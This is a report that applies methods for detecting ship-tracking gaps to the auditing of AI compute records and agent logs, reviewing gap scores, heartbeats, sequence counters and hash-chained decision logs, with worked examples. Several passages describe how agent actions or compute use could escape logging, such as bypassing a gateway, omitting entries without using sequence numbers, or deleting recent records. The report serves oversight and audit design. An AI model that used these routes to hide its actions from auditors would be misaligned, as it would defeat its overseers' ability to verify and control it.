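# Reading gaps in AI compute and agent logs with methods from ship tracking

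## What ship tracking, compute records and agent logs record, and what a gap can mean

Ships regularly broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Researchers use these broadcasts to follow fishing fleets, and some now also study the gaps in them. A vessel that disappears from the record at the edge of another country's fishing grounds and reappears two days later may have had a broken radio, or it may have gone in to fish without a licence.

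An auditor of an AI developer faces a similar problem. The developer keeps records of how it used its chips and what its AI agents did. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. If some of that activity was never recorded, the auditor has to infer this from the records that do exist. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do this with the maritime methods. This report therefore bases its comparison of ships with chips and agents on how the records work, and treats the fisheries findings as evidence about fisheries only.

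In both settings a gap is a stretch of time, or a place in a sequence, where an expected record is missing. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which records to expect.

### How AIS works

A ship's transponder gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it automatically over VHF radio. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)*, Class A units, the more powerful type, send a report every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. Each 168-bit report contains the vessel's identity number, coordinates, speed, course, heading, rate of turn and a status code (7 means "engaged in fishing"). Every six minutes, a longer message adds the ship's name, type and destination.

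The format does not number messages in sequence, so a receiver can detect missing reports only by noticing that reports have stopped arriving at their usual pace.

A ship under way sends at least 8,640 reports a day, and most of those sent close to land are received. The signal reaches about 40 nautical miles (74 km), according to *Satellite*, the European Space Agency's overview of AIS reception from orbit. The American shore network alone has more than 130 stations and receives over 120 million messages a day, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems (Per ITU-R M.1371 And IEC Standards)*. Farther out, only satellites and other ships can receive the reports. Seta, Matsukura and colleagues (2016) describe a satellite that covers a circle about 1,000 km in radius and is near any one vessel for only 10 to 15 minutes as it passes. In busy waters, signals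 from ships inside that circle overlap, and the satellite loses some of them. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, accept an area for study if satellites there receive more than ten positions per vessel per day. Ten positions are a small fraction of the reports a ship sends each day, but they are enough to follow it across an ocean.

AIS was built to prevent collisions and only later used to monitor fishing, and the crew's control over the device reflects that history. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea* that operators decide whether the unit transmits, how often, and whether the position it gives is true. In the waters between Australia, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, they found many vessels with units set to transmit at long intervals, such as hourly. *AIS transponders*, from the IMO, the UN's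 shipping agency, summarises the rule that large ships on international voyages must carry AIS and, with exceptions, keep it on. Most fishing vessels fall outside that rule. Their crews can generally switch the device off without penalty, according to *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, an explainer from Global Fishing Watch, the non-profit whose data Welch and colleagues used.

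### Fishing zones, illegal fishing and the trackers governments require

Where a ship stops broadcasting its position matters because fishing rights change at maritime boundaries. Part V of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives a coastal state sovereign rights over the living resources in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles offshore. A foreign trawler therefore needs permission to fish inside the zone but may not need it outside.

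Researchers hope to find illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. The usual definition comes from the *International Plan of Action* (2001), a voluntary instrument of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). According to FAO's *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing* page, illegal fishing includes fishing in a state's waters without its permission or against its laws. Unreported fishing means that a crew hid its catch from the authorities or misstated it to them. Unregulated fishing includes fishing by stateless vessels in waters that a regional body manages, and fishing of stocks for which no rules exist. IUU fishing is therefore not always a crime, and a silent transponder is not proof that any of it took place.

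Governments that want a more reliable record require a separate device, the vessel monitoring system (VMS). *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (Koehler, 2022) compares the rules of ten regional fisheries bodies. Under all ten sets of rules, a unit on board sends the vessel's identity, position and time by satellite to a monitoring centre on land. The Antarctic body requires a position at least every 15 minutes, the Atlantic tuna commission every two hours from most vessels, and the Indian Ocean commission every four hours. Some centres can also request a vessel's current position, and in the western and central Pacific such a request must get a response within 90 minutes. Koehler recommends sealed units that show whether anyone has opened them.

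American rules require vessels to account for even permitted gaps in tracking. NOAA Fisheries' *Regional Vessel Monitoring Information* lists Gulf of Mexico reef-fish vessels that must report every hour, even when docked. In the Northeast, where tampering with the tracking unit or its signal is prohibited, certain scallop boats may power down the unit at a mooring, but only after sending a power-down code, so the monitoring centre has a record of why their reports stopped.

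VMS is the better record, but outside researchers mostly cannot use it because governments treat the data as commercially sensitive. Welch and colleagues doubt that even authorities in Argentina or West Africa can see the VMS tracks of the distant-water fleets working just beyond their zones. Published research on gaps therefore relies on AIS, which is public, even though the crews it tracks can turn it off.

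### What an AI auditor has to read

An auditor of an AI developer has to work with several kinds of record, each from a different source, rather than a single record comparable to a ship's track. The table shows the common pattern, though arrangements vary between companies, and includes the two ship systems for comparison. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, a chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, and a harness is the software that runs an agent.

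| Record | What it holds | Who writes it | What triggers an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Identity, position, speed | The ship's transponder; receivers ashore and in orbit keep the copies | The clock |
| VMS | Identity, position, time | A government-approved unit on board; a monitoring centre keeps the copies | The clock, or a query from the centre |
| Job schedule | Which job ran on which accelerators, for which team, from when to when | The scheduling software of whoever runs the cluster | A job starts, ends or fails |
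| Billed chip-hours | Time on rented accelerators | The cloud provider | Metering while the customer holds the machines |
| Access log | Who opened which account, file or set of model weights | The login or storage system, under the developer or its cloud provider | An attempt at access |
| Agent trace | Tool calls, messages, changes to files | The harness, usually under the developer or deployer | A step by the agent |
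| Gateway log | Requests passing through a shared checkpoint on their way to a model or the internet | The gateway, under the company's platform team or an outside vendor | A request |
| Power reading | Electricity drawn by a hall or a rack | A meter belonging to the data centre or the utility | The clock |

A developer that owns its chips and runs its own scheduler, harness and gateway writes nearly all the records in the lower part of the table itself. One that rents chips leaves a second record of its compute use in its provider's billing system. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for managing the risks of agents as spread over developers, deployers, cloud providers and the open-source projects whose code the agents use. The evidence is probably spread at least as widely.

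Agent logs call for the most caution, because they can be incomplete even when no one is being dishonest. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list the actions an audit needs to see: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handovers between agents. They find that existing logs often omit or poorly represent failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. In their running example, the log shows an agent reading customer records and sending an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email and that a human approved the reworded one. An auditor with only that log cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the rules.

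A log can also contain a nearly useless entry. If a trace shows that a database call took place but omits the query and the data returned, the action counts as covered in Nian and colleagues' terms, even though nobody can reconstruct what it did.

### Five explanations of a silence

A gap in a record may mean that nothing happened. This is rarely the explanation for a ship, since a vessel at anchor still reports every three minutes. But it is the usual explanation for an agent, which takes no steps when it has no task, so its empty trace is correct.

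A gap can also mean that something happened but the system failed to send a record of it. In February 2008 the GPS constellation grew to 32 satellites, and some older AIS units could not recognise the new one and stopped broadcasting valid positions, though no captain had switched them off. The U.S. Coast Guard still carries a notice about the fault. An agent harness can lose records in a similar way if it crashes while its last few log entries are still in memory.

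The record may instead have been sent but not received. Welch and colleagues list several causes for ships, including interference in crowded waters, uneven coverage by shore stations and satellites, and the switch to weaker satellite reception when a ship leaves coastal range. Similarly, a company's log collector, which gathers entries from thousands of machines, can drop some under heavy load. Any such losses will cluster at busy hours, much as AIS losses cluster in crowded waters, and those are also the hours when an unlogged job would be easiest to overlook.

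Disabling means turning off a reporting device or log on purpose, for any reason. Concealment is the narrower case of disabling or bypassing a record to hide activity from those entitled to see it. Crews disable AIS to avoid pirates or to keep competitors from finding a good fishing ground. An engineer might turn off tracing to save storage or because a contract forbids keeping the customer's data. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11 to 16% of unseen fishing activity in that region to disabling and most of the rest to technical causes.

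Finally, the activity may have taken a route that nobody records. A boat that never carried a transponder has no track in which a gap could appear. Welch and colleagues cite an estimate that vessels with AIS carry out 50 to 80% of fishing operations more than 100 nautical miles from shore, so studies of AIS gaps cannot cover the remaining 20 to 50%. Scheduler and gateway logs can also look complete when activity bypasses them. On a computing cluster, someone with administrator rights can log in to a machine directly and start a program without the scheduler. An agent with command-line access can write a script that contacts an outside server without passing through the gateway.

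These explanations can combine. A captain who knows where reception is poor can switch off the transponder there, leaving a gap that looks like the gaps in other ships' records.

### Records kept by the clock and records kept by event

The comparison between ships and AI systems depends on the fact that a ship at sea always has a position, which it should keep reporting. At the slowest reporting rate for a ship under way, an hour of silence means 360 reports that somebody could have received and did not. Engineers call a record sent at fixed intervals, whether or not anything happened, a heartbeat. AIS works as a heartbeat for fisheries inspectors, although it was never meant to be one.

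Entries in an action log don't arrive at regular intervals, because the harness writes one only when the agent acts. If an agent makes 40 tool calls in an hour and the harness omits one, the auditor sees 39 irregularly spaced entries and no gap that stands out. Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem with their measure of how much of an agent's run a trace covers, which cannot by itself distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase and leave the matter as an open measurement problem. Numbering entries consecutively would help auditors detect lost records, but not actions that never received a number.

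This is probably where the analogy with ship tracking is weakest, though the problem is smaller for some AI records than for others. Accelerators are more like ships than agents are. A chip in a data centre is always busy, idle, switched off or broken, so an auditor with a reliable inventory knows how many chip-hours there are to explain. The schedule's entries are events, but each job has a start and an end, and the time between two jobs needs explaining in a way that the time between two tool calls does not. Ship-tracking methods should therefore be easier to apply to compute records than to agent logs, unless those logs gain something like a heartbeat, an entry made at regular intervals even when the agent does nothing.

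### A fictional developer

Larkmoor is an invented company for trying the methods on numbers. Of its 10,000 accelerators, it owns 6,000 and rents 4,000 from a cloud provider. It uses 5,000 to train a new model, 3,000 to serve customers, 1,500 for research experiments and 500 for safety testing. It also runs 200 agents that write code and maintain its systems. They all run through one harness and reach the internet through one gateway.

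In the 30 days an auditor examines, the accelerators could deliver 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The auditor can check at most 2.88 million of these against the cloud provider's bills. For the other 4.32 million, the auditor has Larkmoor's own job schedule and the power meters in its data centre.

On day 11 the schedule shows no job on 800 of the company's own accelerators between 02:00 and 08:00, and one coding agent's trace is blank for the same six hours. The gap in the schedule is 4,800 chip-hours, under 0.07% of the month's capacity. A power reading for the right racks would be strong evidence of whether those chips were working. The trace may be blank because the agent had nothing to do. If the agent did act and the harness didn't log it, the auditor can learn of it only from a record kept elsewhere.

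## Working out when a record should have appeared

Larkmoor's blank trace on day 11 is a gap only if an entry was due. Fisheries researchers have a harder version of this problem because satellites pick up a small and uneven share of the signals ships send. A missing signal needs explaining only where satellite coverage is good. Welch and colleagues account for this with maps of satellite reception. Ford and colleagues go further and give each gap a score.

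### The gap score

The score starts from a month of AIS data, September 2014, for the part of the Arafura Sea where the zones of Australia, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea meet. The data cover 2,000 vessel-days from more than 400 vessels. Ford and colleagues split each day into 24 hourly bins and counted a bin as a success if at least one report arrived in it. An hour with hundreds of reports therefore counts the same as an hour with one, which suits waters where many crews set their units to transmit hourly. They left out gaps of more than five days.

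They then estimated p, the chance that a report arrives in a given hour, with a generalised additive model. This is a form of regression in which the data determine the shape of the curves. The number of successful hours in a vessel's day follows a binomial distribution with 24 trials and probability p, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s(longitude, latitude) + f(day).

Here s is a smooth surface over the map and f adjusts for daily changes in reception. The output is a map of p for every day of the month. The smooth surface estimates reception in each place partly from data on neighbouring waters. This reduces a problem with the simpler method of dividing the sea into squares and averaging the reception in each, where a ship alone in its square would be compared only with itself. The method also doesn't need examples of ships known to have switched off their transmitters, which hardly anyone has.

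A gap is a run of L missed hours, and its score is

p(1 − p)^L,

the chance of exactly L misses in a row and then a success. The calculation places the missing vessel at its last reported position. Where half of all hours bring a report (p = 0.5), six missed hours score 0.5 × 0.5⁶ = 0.008. Where nine in ten do (p = 0.9), two missed hours score 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. The two gaps are about equally surprising, although one is three times as long.

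Some vessels have bad equipment, so Ford and colleagues divide each gap's score by the vessel's average gap score. Suppose p is 0.5 throughout and a ship has ten gaps of six hours each. Every gap scores 0.008, which is also the average, so each ratio is 1 and no gap stands out. A second ship has nine one-hour gaps, scoring 0.25 each, and one six-hour gap, scoring 0.008. Its average is about 0.226, so the six-hour gap has a ratio of 0.035, which marks it as unusual for that ship.

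In the Arafura Sea, Ford and colleagues treated gaps with an undivided score below 0.05 as high-risk. These gaps had a median length of around 36 hours. The vessels with high-risk gaps included several with known links to IUU fishing, but also tugs, pilot boats and military ships. Many of the gaps lay along the EEZ boundaries, especially where ships coming from the east left Australian waters and entered a projecting strip of Papua New Guinea's zone. A foreign-flagged oil tanker had repeated gaps there. Ford and colleagues think it was probably refuelling illegal fishing boats, based on its location and the vessels it was near. A refrigerated cargo ship showed a similar pattern.

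To test the score, they picked a third of the vessels at random and inserted artificial gaps into their records. The gaps lasted 1 to 18 hours and recurred every one to five days, with 100 simulations for each combination of length and interval. The altered vessels moved up the risk ranking by 25 to 80 places on average, and gaps of 10 to 12 hours had the largest effect. The ranking therefore responds to added gaps, but the test can't show how many of the real gaps among the top-ranked vessels were deliberate, since nobody knew which ones were.

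### Where the score misleads

Raising (1 − p) to the power L treats each hour as independent of the others, but real causes of silence, such as a broken antenna, last for hours. Ford and colleagues found that many shore receivers have daily patterns and spells of inactivity, so their model includes the day. However, it applies one value of p to all 24 hours of that day.

If a receiver works perfectly for 18 hours a day and shuts down for six hours every night, the model gives p = 18/24 = 0.75. The nightly gap then scores 0.75 × 0.25⁶, or about 1 in 5,500, even though it happens every night to every ship in range. The obvious remedy is to check whether nearby ships have the same gap. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026), a study of interference with satellite navigation, marks an interval as anomalous if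 it is long compared with that vessel's own median, then checks whether several vessels had gaps at the same time. If they did, a regional cause is more likely.

The 0.05 cut-off has a separate problem. The score can never exceed p, so where p is below 0.05, every gap counts as high-risk, even a single missed hour in a place where reports almost never arrive. The formula also implies that, if p stays the same throughout a gap, any silence of seven hours or more counts as high-risk, however bad the reception. For L = 7, the score peaks at 0.049, when p is 1/8.

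This happens because the score gives the chance of a gap of exactly L hours, and where gap lengths vary widely, any particular length is rare. The chance of a gap of at least L hours, (1 − p)^L, does not have this problem, as the last column shows.

| Chance of a report in an hour, p | Missed hours, L | Score: exactly L hours | At least L hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
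| 0.04 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.66 |

Dividing by the ship's own average helps when the ship spends the whole month in poor reception, because all its scores are low. It helps much less when the ship sails from good reception into bad.

Ford and colleagues consider the biggest limitation to be the "normalisation of abnormal behaviour". The model learns what is normal from the same ships it assesses, so if every crew in an area switches off, it treats silence there as normal. Suppose true reception would give p = 0.9, but crews keep their units off half the time, so the model learns p = 0.45. A six-hour gap then scores 0.012 instead of 0.0000009. Smoothing reduces the problem if crews in the surrounding waters keep transmitting. Dividing by the vessel's average probably makes habitual offenders harder to detect, because a captain who switches off every week looks like one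 with a faulty radio.

### Learning expected reception from unlabelled data

In *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023), Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues replace the map of p with a neural network. They had about four billion messages that four Norwegian satellites collected during 2020, but no list of which silences were deliberate. So they trained the network to predict from a ship's last 25 messages whether another would arrive within ten minutes, which they could check against the archive.

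The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. Its inputs include speed, position, time of day, and the time and distance between successive messages. It can therefore learn some of the patterns that a single daily p leaves out, such as satellites receiving a ship's messages in short bursts. The system raises an alert when the network predicts a message and none arrives. Bernabé and colleagues excluded ships whose messages stopped within 5 km of a port, where switching off the transmitter is often legal.

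The network predicted reception correctly in 99.5 to 99.8% of cases. A model trained only on January's data did almost as well over the rest of the year as one retrained every month (99.67% against 99.75% on average). In 8,868 of the 2.25 million cases where no message arrived, about 0.4%, the network had predicted that one would.

Those accuracy figures measure how well the network predicts reception, and Bernabé and colleagues state that they guarantee nothing about how well it detects shutdowns. Each of the 8,868 alerts could be a crew switching off its transponder or an error by the network. For validation, they grouped the alerts and looked for patterns. One group that stood out was about 50 fishing vessels that disappeared 10 to 20 times in the year beside Argentina's EEZ, sometimes for several days, and anchored in Montevideo before and after. A 2021 report by the conservation group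 Oceana had described vessels vanishing in the same waters.

Detecting a known case without prior information about it is evidence that the method works, but this is a single, conspicuous case. It gives no estimate of how many alerts were false or how many shutdowns the network missed. The training data also include deliberate silences, labelled only as "no message", so the network can learn that silence is normal wherever switching off is common. The gap score has the same weakness.

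Bernabé and colleagues' method does have an advantage in speed. It can raise an alert after ten minutes, although the satellites may take up to 96 minutes to deliver the data. Bernabé and colleagues consider Ford and colleagues' method better suited to analysis after the event, because its confidence starts low and builds as the silence continues.

A more recent paper, *Attention-Aware Graph Neural Network Modeling for AIS Reception Area Prediction* (Renaud, Iphar and Napoli, 2025), uses terrain and weather to predict where a receiver should pick up AIS signals. Its network outperforms a standard radio-propagation model. The predictions are meant to check whether a ship could really be where it claims to be. They might also help interpret gaps, because terrain and weather stay the same when a fleet agrees to go silent. But the network still learns from messages that crews chose to send, so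 it would only partly protect against coordinated silence.

### Giving AI records an expected rate

Researchers who track ships have to estimate p because they cannot redesign AIS. People who build logging systems for AI can decide in advance when entries are due, and an auditor can ask for a design that makes missing entries visible.

An auditor can already use chip capacity to work out how much compute the logs should account for, provided the inventory is correct. If Larkmoor's scheduler also logged idle time, the auditor could immediately tell whether the 800 accelerators with no recorded job on day 11 were idle or had missing records.

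Agent logs have no such capacity to measure against, so an auditor needs another source for the expected rate, such as a sequence counter, which numbers records consecutively, or a heartbeat. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) show why an auditor needs both. They consider an adversary who can block or delay messages to a monitor but cannot forge them.

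If records 12 and 14 arrive without 13, then 13 existed and is missing, though it may still be on its way. Numbering alone is not enough to detect the loss of the last record, because no later number follows it. It also fails when a source goes completely quiet. Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees only events cannot distinguish a silenced source from an idle one if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

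Their solution is for each source to send one small message, called a heartbeat, per time window, containing the highest number it has issued so far. In the case of the blank trace at Larkmoor, suppose the agent's last entry before 02:00 was number 5,120. If heartbeats kept arriving until 08:00 and all carried 5,120, no numbered entry is missing. If the last heartbeat carried 5,131, eleven entries are missing. If the heartbeats stopped as well, the auditor cannot treat the trace as empty, because no message shows whether the agent issued entries during those hours.

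Kekatos and colleagues tested the design on a simulated surveillance swarm of four robots, with a language model planning the missions. They counted false all-clears, in which the monitor reported that all was well although a violation had occurred and the evidence had not arrived. An ordinary central monitor gave a false all-clear in three of nine incidents, and theirs gave none. The check on sequence numbers and the clock that detects missing heartbeats each caught failures that the other missed. Removing the check led to one false all-clear, from a dropped message, and removing the clock led to two, from a jammed robot.

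The heartbeat took up only 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per window. Without it, the monitor gave 25 false all-clears in 72 checks, even though the robots were still sending every event report. With it, the monitor gave no false all-clears in 69 checks.

Two details of the design matter for AI logs. First, the source must number its own entries. If a central collector numbers them as they arrive, entries lost on the way never get a number, and if the collector fails, the numbering can be lost too. Second, a source that leaves must record its departure in the log. When the monitor treated silent robots as having left, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it treated them as still present, it left 27 checks unresolved, although the robot's departure had settled them. Recording departures eliminated both problems. American scallop boats that send a power-down code before switching off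 their trackers follow the same principle.

The guarantee depends on sources reporting their own activity honestly. That is a large assumption when the source is a harness run by the company the auditor is investigating. The company could have the harness leave an action out of the log without using up a sequence number, and the heartbeats would continue as normal.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose putting the counters where agents cannot control them. In their design, separate recorders number every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and task handover. Before the system starts, the operator also publishes a signed list of the channels the recorders cover and the known channels they don't. An investigator can then distinguish a missing record from one the operator never said would be kept. An action through an uncovered channel still leaves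 no gap in the numbering. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, also finds that counting by sequence numbers becomes unreliable when actions bypass the numbered gateway or when records disappear in blocks.

Programs that monitor agents can fail too, so *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has them send status reports of their own. If a monitor stops reporting, the protocol recommends treating this as an incident in itself, for example by restricting the agents it was monitoring until it reports again.

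If an operator did collect heartbeats, an auditor could apply the gap score to them, with p as the share of heartbeats that normally arrive from a given machine at a given hour. Nobody appears to have tried this. The score would still wrongly treat misses as independent. If 98% of an agent's ten-minute windows normally contain a heartbeat, six hours without one are 36 misses in a row, and the score is too small to mean anything. A crashed collector is far more likely than 36 separate accidents, so the auditor should first check the heartbeats of the other 199 agents.

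### No action before its record

A stricter design delays the action until its record is stored. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measures how well this works in Oathpost, a system that checks each tool call by an agent against a company's rules and allows it, denies it or sends it to a human for approval. Oathpost writes each decision to a database and sends it to the agent only after the database confirms that the record is stored. If the record cannot be stored, the agent gets an error message instead of a decision.

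The company chooses whether a call runs after an error. Under the "fail-closed" setting, it does not. Under "fail-open", the default, the call runs, but the software on the agent's side first saves a gap marker, a note that the call was unchecked.

Oathpost links its records in a hash chain. Each record carries a code computed from its own contents and the previous record's code, so changing an old record breaks the chain. This protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody altered an entry after it was written, but not its completeness, meaning that everything that should be in the log is there. If the newest records disappear, the links between the remaining records are still valid.

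Shaw therefore tested completeness from outside. The requesting program kept its own list of the answers it received, and Shaw compared that list with the chain to check for answers without a record, duplicate records, and records that matched no request. Separate checks covered the chain itself and whether calls followed the fail-closed or fail-open setting.

The main test had 70 runs, each lasting 75 seconds at 30 requests per second. Five runs were controls, and in each of the other 65 Shaw caused one of 13 faults, such as crashing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision was in the chain exactly once. Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed records before they were safely on disk. After crashes in five runs, seven decisions that the agent's side had already received were gone,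 but all five chains still passed verification.

A further 17,810 calls tested what agents did. After database crashes, 199 calls under the fail-closed setting did not run, while 62 calls under the fail-open setting ran and left gap markers. No fail-closed call ran without a stored permission.

A stored permission, however, does not prove that a call ran. In the main test, 287 requests got no answer even though the chain contained a decision for them, and 4,548 answers arrived after the agent's side would have stopped waiting. An auditor who counts the entries in such a log will overcount the actions.

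Storing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays, and individual repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. At the median rate, if Larkmoor's 200 agents shared one chain, each could make a call about every 3.4 seconds. Separate chains don't delay each other, so a company could divide its agents among several. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a production system would have different limits.

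The tests covered only accidental faults. A dishonest operator could delete the newest records before the next signed checkpoint covered them, and several hundred records at a time were not yet covered. Shaw also assumes that every call goes through Oathpost. An auditor therefore can't use the design to work out how many entries to expect in an hour. But each action that goes through Oathpost under the fail-closed setting should have a record, so if an email reaches the recipient's inbox and the chain has no entry for it, a crash is a poor explanation.

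### Logs with no expected rate

Many AI logs have none of these features. Ordinary agent traces, access logs and gateway logs gain entries only when something happens, so an hour without an entry doesn't count as a missed hour, and the gap score can't be calculated.

An auditor could try using past activity as a substitute, much as the study of navigation interference uses each vessel's median interval. This might work for a customer-service agent that handles hundreds of requests an hour, day and night. A coding agent works in bursts when people give it tasks, so a quiet night is normal. For that kind of agent, the auditor has to work out from the tasks themselves when records should appear. If Larkmoor's ticket system shows that someone assigned the agent a task at 01:50 and that the agent delivered finished code at 07:30, the trace should contain the steps in between.

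## Testing whether gaps cluster where hiding would pay

An auditor can use an expected reporting rate to pick out surprising gaps, but the rate gives little evidence of what caused them. When a ship or an account has many gaps, their locations can help identify the cause. Faults should occur wherever the equipment is in use, while deliberate gaps should be more common where someone has a reason to hide.

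### The redistribution test

Rodríguez, Irigoien and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of suspicious behavior through anomalies in the tracking data*, looked for such places across the world's fishing fleet. Their satellite AIS data from 2014 contained 244 million positions from 112,535 fishing vessels. They defined a silence anomaly as more than 24 hours between two consecutive positions from the same vessel, unless the vessel was in port when the silence began. They found about 770,000 silence anomalies, equal to 0.3% of the positions.

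They divided the sea into cells half a degree on each side, about 55 km from north to south, and removed every cell that contained a port. They assigned each gap to the cell where the vessel last reported its position before the gap. The vessel may have spent most of the gap elsewhere, since a ship at ten knots covers 240 nautical miles in a day.

Rodríguez and colleagues then tested one vessel at a time. They kept the vessel's number of gaps fixed and redistributed the gaps at random among the cells it had visited, with probabilities proportional to the number of positions received from it in each cell. A vessel with 30% of its positions in one cell would therefore get, on average, 30% of its gaps there. They repeated this 1,000 times per vessel. A cell's p-value is the share of repetitions in which it received at least as many gaps as it really had. They kept the vessel's gaps as significant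 in cells where p was below 0.01 and discarded the rest.

This filter removed 78% of the gaps. About 169,000 remained, spread over 5,758 cells and 16,000 vessels. A looser threshold of 0.05 would have kept 239,000.

This test compares each vessel only with itself, so it can miss a crew that switches off its transponder equally often everywhere. The gap score divided by a vessel's average has the same limitation.

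### Clusters at zone limits and protected areas

The significant gaps were most common in the northeast Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the waters off East Asia. Their number fell with distance from the coast, then more than doubled near 200 nautical miles, where most EEZs end. Vessels at least 40 m long accounted for most of that increase. Gaps also clustered along the edge of Russia's zone and in disputed waters near Japan and the Koreas. There were few gaps near the boundary between the Greek and Libyan zones, but the vessels that went there had gaps on most of their visits.

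The peak at 200 nautical miles is the most persuasive of these results. Welch and colleagues used a different method on data from 2017 to 2019 and found a peak at the same distance. They caution that this is partly because many of the world's busiest fishing grounds lie just outside EEZs. But off Argentina, Russia and Peru, the share of suspected switch-offs exceeded the share of fishing.

The evidence from protected areas is much weaker, because the two areas involved did not exist in 2014. Rodríguez and colleagues found gaps along the edges of both, one west of Scotland and one off New England, and concluded that such clusters clearly point to illegal practices. The Scottish area dates from 25 September 2020, according to *West of Scotland MPA* (2020) from JNCC, the British government's adviser on nature conservation. A ban on bottom-fishing gear throughout that area took effect only in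 October 2025. President Obama created the New England area on 15 September 2016 with a proclamation in the Federal Register, *Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument* (2016).

Crews may have been breaking other rules in those places, but they can't have been hiding from these. A simpler explanation is that the same seabed features probably attracted fishing boats first and conservation rules later. JNCC describes the Scottish boundary as roughly following the 800 m depth contour, and the American proclamation describes canyons and underwater mountains where rising currents feed large schools of fish.

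Rodríguez and colleagues also traced the gaps to the ports that vessels visited before and after them, and suggested these ports as targets for inspection. Just 164 ports accounted for 85% of the links between gaps and ports. But across countries, the number of gaps linked to a country's ports correlated at 0.91 with the amount of fishing those ports supported, so the list mostly reflects where the large fleets are based.

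### Poor reception can produce the same clusters

The test assumes that a gap is equally likely to begin at any received position. Poor reception violates this assumption by making long silences more frequent. It also leaves fewer positions in the data, so the expected number of gaps is lowest in the areas where poor reception causes the most gaps.

Suppose a vessel keeps its transponder on for 100 days in open water, where satellites pick up 40 positions a day, and 100 days in a crowded cell, where they pick up four. If the satellites pick up positions at random times, the chance that more than 24 hours pass between consecutive positions in the crowded cell is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The 400 positions there therefore produce about seven gaps, while the open water produces practically none. The crowded cell holds 400 of the vessel's 4,400 positions, or one in eleven. If the seven gaps were redistributed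 at random among all positions, the chance that they would all fall in the crowded cell is (1/11)⁷, about 1 in 19 million. The cell therefore easily passes the filter, even though the transponder stayed on.

To test the effect of uneven coverage, Rodríguez and colleagues simulated cells with very different numbers of positions but the same chance of a gap after each position, and the filter correctly discarded every gap. They also showed that a cell with few positions needs a larger increase in its gap rate to pass, and concluded that poorly covered waters should pass less often. This holds if coverage affects only the number of positions. In the example above, poor coverage also raises the gap rate, and the filter responds to a higher rate whatever the cause.

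They also argue that 24 hours is too long for heavy traffic to explain most of the gaps. This argument is plausible for a vessel that satellites usually detect 40 times a day, but much less so for one they detect four times a day.

The locations of the clusters add to the doubt. Many of the significant gaps lie in the waters around Europe and the Asia-Pacific countries, where satellites have trouble receiving signals from every ship, according to Spire Maritime (2020), a company that sells satellite AIS data.

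Most of the anomalies (87.1%) are also within 100 km of the coast. (In their 2022 preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues put this share at 94.9%, with the same total of 770,000 gaps and the same 22% significant.) Welch and colleagues exclude waters within 50 nautical miles (93 km) of shore, where gaps are a less reliable sign of switching off, so their study would leave out most of these anomalies. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the coastal concentration makes silence a possible proxy for illegal activity. But they also attribute the concentration to crews switching off their transponders on the way to port, which is often legal.

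A better measure of exposure, the opportunity for a gap to occur, would strengthen the test. Ford and colleagues' map of expected reception could provide one. Researchers could use it to estimate how many long gaps each cell would produce if no crew switched off its transponder, then redistribute the gaps in those proportions. In the example, nearly all seven gaps would then fall in the crowded cell, and the test would find nothing unusual.

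### Applying the test to accounts and projects

An auditor could in principle use the redistribution test on any records where each gap has a known location, because nothing in the test is specific to the sea. The table lists possible counterparts for the parts of the test in AI compute and agent logs.

| | Ships | Agent logs | Compute records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Over 24 hours between positions | Missing sequence numbers or heartbeats | Chip-hours with neither a job nor an idle entry |
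| Whose gaps to redistribute | One vessel's | One account's | One team's |
| Cell | A half-degree square of sea | A project, a tool or an hour of the day | A project, a group of machines or an hour of the day |
| Border | The edge of an EEZ | Restricted data, or a tool that needs approval | An amount of training compute that triggers legal duties |

Unlike a ship nearing a line on a map, a training run can approach a compute threshold from only one side, because its total only grows. An auditor would look at runs whose logged totals end just below the threshold. If these runs have more unexplained chip-hours than similar runs with much lower totals, the missing hours may be keeping their logged totals under the threshold.

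The auditor should also check that the rule was in force, or at least announced, when the gap occurred. Otherwise the result could be as misleading as the fishing study's result for protected areas.

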